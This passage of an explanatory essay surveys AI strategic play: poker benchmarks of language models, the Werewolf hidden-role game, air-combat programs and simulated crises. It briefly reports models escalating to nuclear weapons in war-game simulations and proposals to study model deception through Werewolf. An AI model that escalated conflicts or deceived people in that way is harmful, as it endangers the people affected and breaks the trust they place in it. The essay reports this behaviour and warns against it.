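The clearest military result comes from air combat, where conditions are unusually close to a game's. In August 2020, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held simulated dogfights in which a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The physics was known, each fight had a clear winner, and the program received the enemy's exact position, which a real pilot would have to estimate. DARPA and the US Air Force later flew a program-controlled jet, with safety pilots on board, against a crewed F-16, but didn't say who won.

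Los Angeles airport has used a game-theoretic system called ARMOR to randomise police checkpoints since 2007, when no program had yet beaten professionals at no-limit poker. The aim is to be unpredictable, as when a poker player mixes bluffs with strong hands. Security officials supplied the payoffs by estimating how bad an attack on each target would be, so the quality of the schedule depended on their estimates.

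### Language models at the poker table

General-purpose language models don't need a simulator, because they are trained on a great deal of text about strategy. Poker is a good test of whether they can apply it. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) matched eight models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o4-mini, against traditional algorithms. All eight lost to CFR+ in Leduc hold'em and to Deep CFR in limit hold'em. Each pairing lasted only 100 hands, so the size of any one loss means little, but losing all sixteen pairings is hard to attribute to luck.

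In their written reasoning, the models relied on rules of thumb and got basic facts wrong, and they sometimes acted against their own conclusions. GPT-4o called a king and a ten a weak hand, although that hand wins about 60% of the time. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, reasoned that it should fold a ten and a three, and then raised. Training a model on about 5,000 expert examples, followed by reinforcement learning, made its explanations sound more professional but didn't make it competitive. Teaching it to consult a solver worked much better, but that improvement reflects the solver's skill at poker more than the model's.

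The models in that study are now old. Provost and colleagues tested later ones for 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard's program, using AIVAT to reduce luck. GPT-4 lost 1,362 mbb/hand, about twice as much as a player who always folds would lose. GPT-5.3, released less than three years later, lost 160. Even GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as suited, and the mistake usually persisted for the rest of the hand. Claude Opus 4.6 once held a seven and a four, with two more fours among the public cards, but wrote that it had a king and a queen and "complete air", meaning a worthless hand.

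Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, argue that such models have learned the right principles but apply the wrong one during play. Their system uses ordinary code to sort the hand into one of 23 classes, describe the public cards, and match the betting so far to one of about 60 patterns. The model then receives only the advice that fits. Each hand also has a budget for betting and calling, and every earlier bet uses up some of it, with large bets using more. A strong pair, for example, might be worth betting in two rounds. The model chooses among the actions that remain.

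The table shows losses to GTO Wizard's program in mbb/hand, with standard errors.

| Player | Ordinary prompt | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 132 ± 25 | 57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 ± 86 | 80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 170 ± 28 | 87 ± 64 |
| PokerSkill's rules, no language model | | 132 ± 19 |
| Slumbot, a 2018 champion program | 194 ± 41 | |

GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill did clearly better than either the model or the rules alone. The gains for the two Claude models could be due to luck. The table uses the ±86 margin that Provost and colleagues published for Claude Opus 4.6 with an ordinary prompt. Li and colleagues report ±44 for the same test, which would make the model's gain look more certain.

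All three models with PokerSkill lost less than Slumbot did, but Slumbot played its match in 2022 and never faced them directly. The system runs no solver during play, but it still contains some solver knowledge, because its human authors spent years studying game-theoretic strategy before they wrote the rules.

These losses may understate the models' weaknesses, because GTO Wizard's program doesn't adapt to punish predictable play. GPT-5.3 re-raised before the flop only with its very best hands. An opponent who noticed could fold to those raises and lose very little.

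### Matches between models

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a poker contest run by Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle, in which ten models each played 20,000 hands against every other model. Each model could see the previous hands in a series of up to 100, including the cards its opponent had folded, which should have made opponents easier to read than in ordinary poker. GPT-5.2 won 466 mbb/hand and beat every other model. GPT-5 mini lost 949 mbb/hand, more than if it had folded every hand.

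*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) rates 28 models at heads-up no-limit hold'em. GPT-6 Astra leads with 439 points, followed by GPT-5.5 with 412 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 379, though the confidence intervals of the top two overlap. GPT-5.2 is still fifth with 363, and Astra's expected score against it is only about 61%. Newer models don't always play better. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 is rated 352, while its successors Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are rated 299 and 311. The ratings compare models only with each other, so they don't show how Astra would do against a solver or a professional.

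Outside games, a strategist often has to learn about a particular opponent from a few encounters. Language models have been poor at this in poker. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tested models against exploitable opponents with and without memory of earlier hands. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 running in the Claude Code tool, gained 58.5 ± 29.4 units of reward from memory over 120 hands or episodes. With a notepad instead, the same model scored 201.6 ± 29.9 units lower than without memory.

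Singla, Garg and Singh (2026), in *Poker Arena*, found no reliable benefit from memory either. They ran 50 short tournaments among seven models. Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips by far and finished first 14 times, but ranked only fifth on the average of nine skill scores, including bluffing and reading opponents. The study covers just 1,000 hands, so the chip ranking could change with more play. The skill scores may also measure the wrong things.

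### Werewolf, crises and negotiations

Werewolf is a game of hidden roles and open discussion. In Kaggle's version, eight models play as two werewolves and six villagers, including a Seer, who can learn other players' identities, and a Doctor, who can protect someone. The werewolves secretly eliminate a player each night, and during the day everyone talks and votes on whom to remove. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran about 31,500 games and used a rating that separates a model's skill from the luck of its role.

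Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash ranked highest at Werewolf and did well both as werewolves and as villagers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast were weak as the Seer, which suggests they had trouble sharing what they knew without attracting suspicion. Gemini 3 Pro was also the best at chess, but it lost 152 mbb/hand at poker. GPT-5.2, the best poker player, came fourth at chess.

The report on these contests nevertheless calls the skills that games require "directly applicable" to finance, supply chains and disaster response, although it tested none of these. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, similarly claims that Werewolf tests abilities needed for office collaboration. If a model's rank can fall from first to eighth between two games with similar text prompts, its rank in a game is weak evidence of how it would perform in a real negotiation. Kelly also suggests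 using Werewolf to study how well models deceive and detect deception without real-world consequences. That use is easier to defend, but all the players were models, and the results may not apply to people, who were easier to persuade than copies of CICERO.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of a language model run eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation could negotiate, trade, build up its forces or attack, and another model described the consequences. All five models they tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, even when the scenario began without a crisis. A few runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

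In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of them.

These simulations are useful warnings against giving a model such decisions, but they can't show whether it is a good strategist. The rules of poker determine who won, whereas in Rivera and colleagues' simulation another model decided the consequences of a blockade. Models may also treat the exercise as fiction, where nuclear crises often end badly. Negotiation tests avoid the first problem by assigning points to each outcome, but this removes much of the real task, which is to find out what the other side wants.

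### From poker search to longer reasoning

Poker research may have influenced general AI less through its programs than through the lesson that thinking longer before acting can greatly improve performance. Noam Brown later joined OpenAI and worked on o1, the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering. In a 2024 TED talk, he said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds a hand helped as much as scaling up its model and training 100,000 times. Most of Libratus's advantage over an earlier program also came from search.

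Early language models resembled a blueprint strategy, because almost all of their computation happened before anyone asked a question. Brown argued that they too would gain more from thinking longer than from scaling up their training further. The later success of reasoning models supports his argument, but it doesn't show that poker research was necessary, since other researchers were already getting better answers by asking models to write out their steps.

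A poker search tests each action against the exact rules, but a model reasoning about a negotiation has only its own guesses about how people will respond. Longer reasoning may therefore build on a mistake instead of correcting it. This can happen in poker too, when a model misreads its cards and then reasons carefully about the wrong hand.

More reasoning also hasn't clearly helped the models at poker. In Provost and colleagues' test, GPT-5.3 lost 182 ± 39 mbb/hand at its "High" reasoning setting and 160 ± 30 at "Extra High", which cost 3.6 times as much. The difference is well within the margin of error. Li and colleagues suspect that extra reasoning can even hurt by giving a model more principles to weigh and no way to rank them. Their evidence is thin because they compared different models rather than giving the same model more time.

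### How dangerous is cheap strategy?

One reason for concern is the falling cost of training. Libratus took about 15 million core-hours, according to Li and colleagues, while Pluribus and Ataraxos each needed less than $8,000 of computing for their final training. If that trend extends beyond games, anyone who can simulate a conflict well could afford to compute a strategy better than any human's. Auctions with published rules and some kinds of air combat are plausible early cases. The first side to have such a strategy could gain a large advantage before others knew to look for it.

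Language models may also take over work that used to need specialists. In *Abstraction Agent*, a model reads a game's written rules and produces the simplified version that a solver needs. In two poker endgames, the resulting strategies were up to 62% less exploitable than those from ordinary equity buckets. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had models write poker programs that competed at six-player tables, and Claude 4 Sonnet's programs did best. Combining language models with solvers would matter more than either alone, because a language model could turn a vague situation into a formal game and a solver could then find a strong strategy for it.

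The strongest reason to doubt that these results extend beyond games is that they depend on an accurate simulator. A solver will use any strategy that wins in the simulation, even one that wins only because the simulation is wrong. Ataraxos's search, when unrestrained, exploited errors in its own model of the opponent in this way. A military planner's model of an enemy would contain much larger errors, and the enemy would have a strong incentive to make them worse. Writing down the rules of poker is easy because people have already agreed on them. The two endgames in *Abstraction Agent* are therefore weak evidence of whether a model could formalise a trade dispute, where the parties disagree about what is at stake.

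Opponents outside games can also refuse to compete on terms that favor the stronger strategist. A company that loses every auction to a better bidding program can lobby for new rules, and a country that is losing in the air can attack airfields or find allies. These responses limit how much power a side gains from superior strategy in one contest, but they take time, and a short conflict might end before the losing side can respond.

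General models don't need an exact simulator, but so far they play much worse than specialised programs. They improved fast enough from GPT-4 to GPT-5.3 that the gap could close within a few years, though the uneven ratings of newer models make that hard to predict. Even a model that matched the best solvers at poker might have learned skills that apply mostly to poker. A better warning sign of general strategic ability would be a model that beat experienced people in an unfamiliar conflict with hidden information, after reading only a rough description of it.
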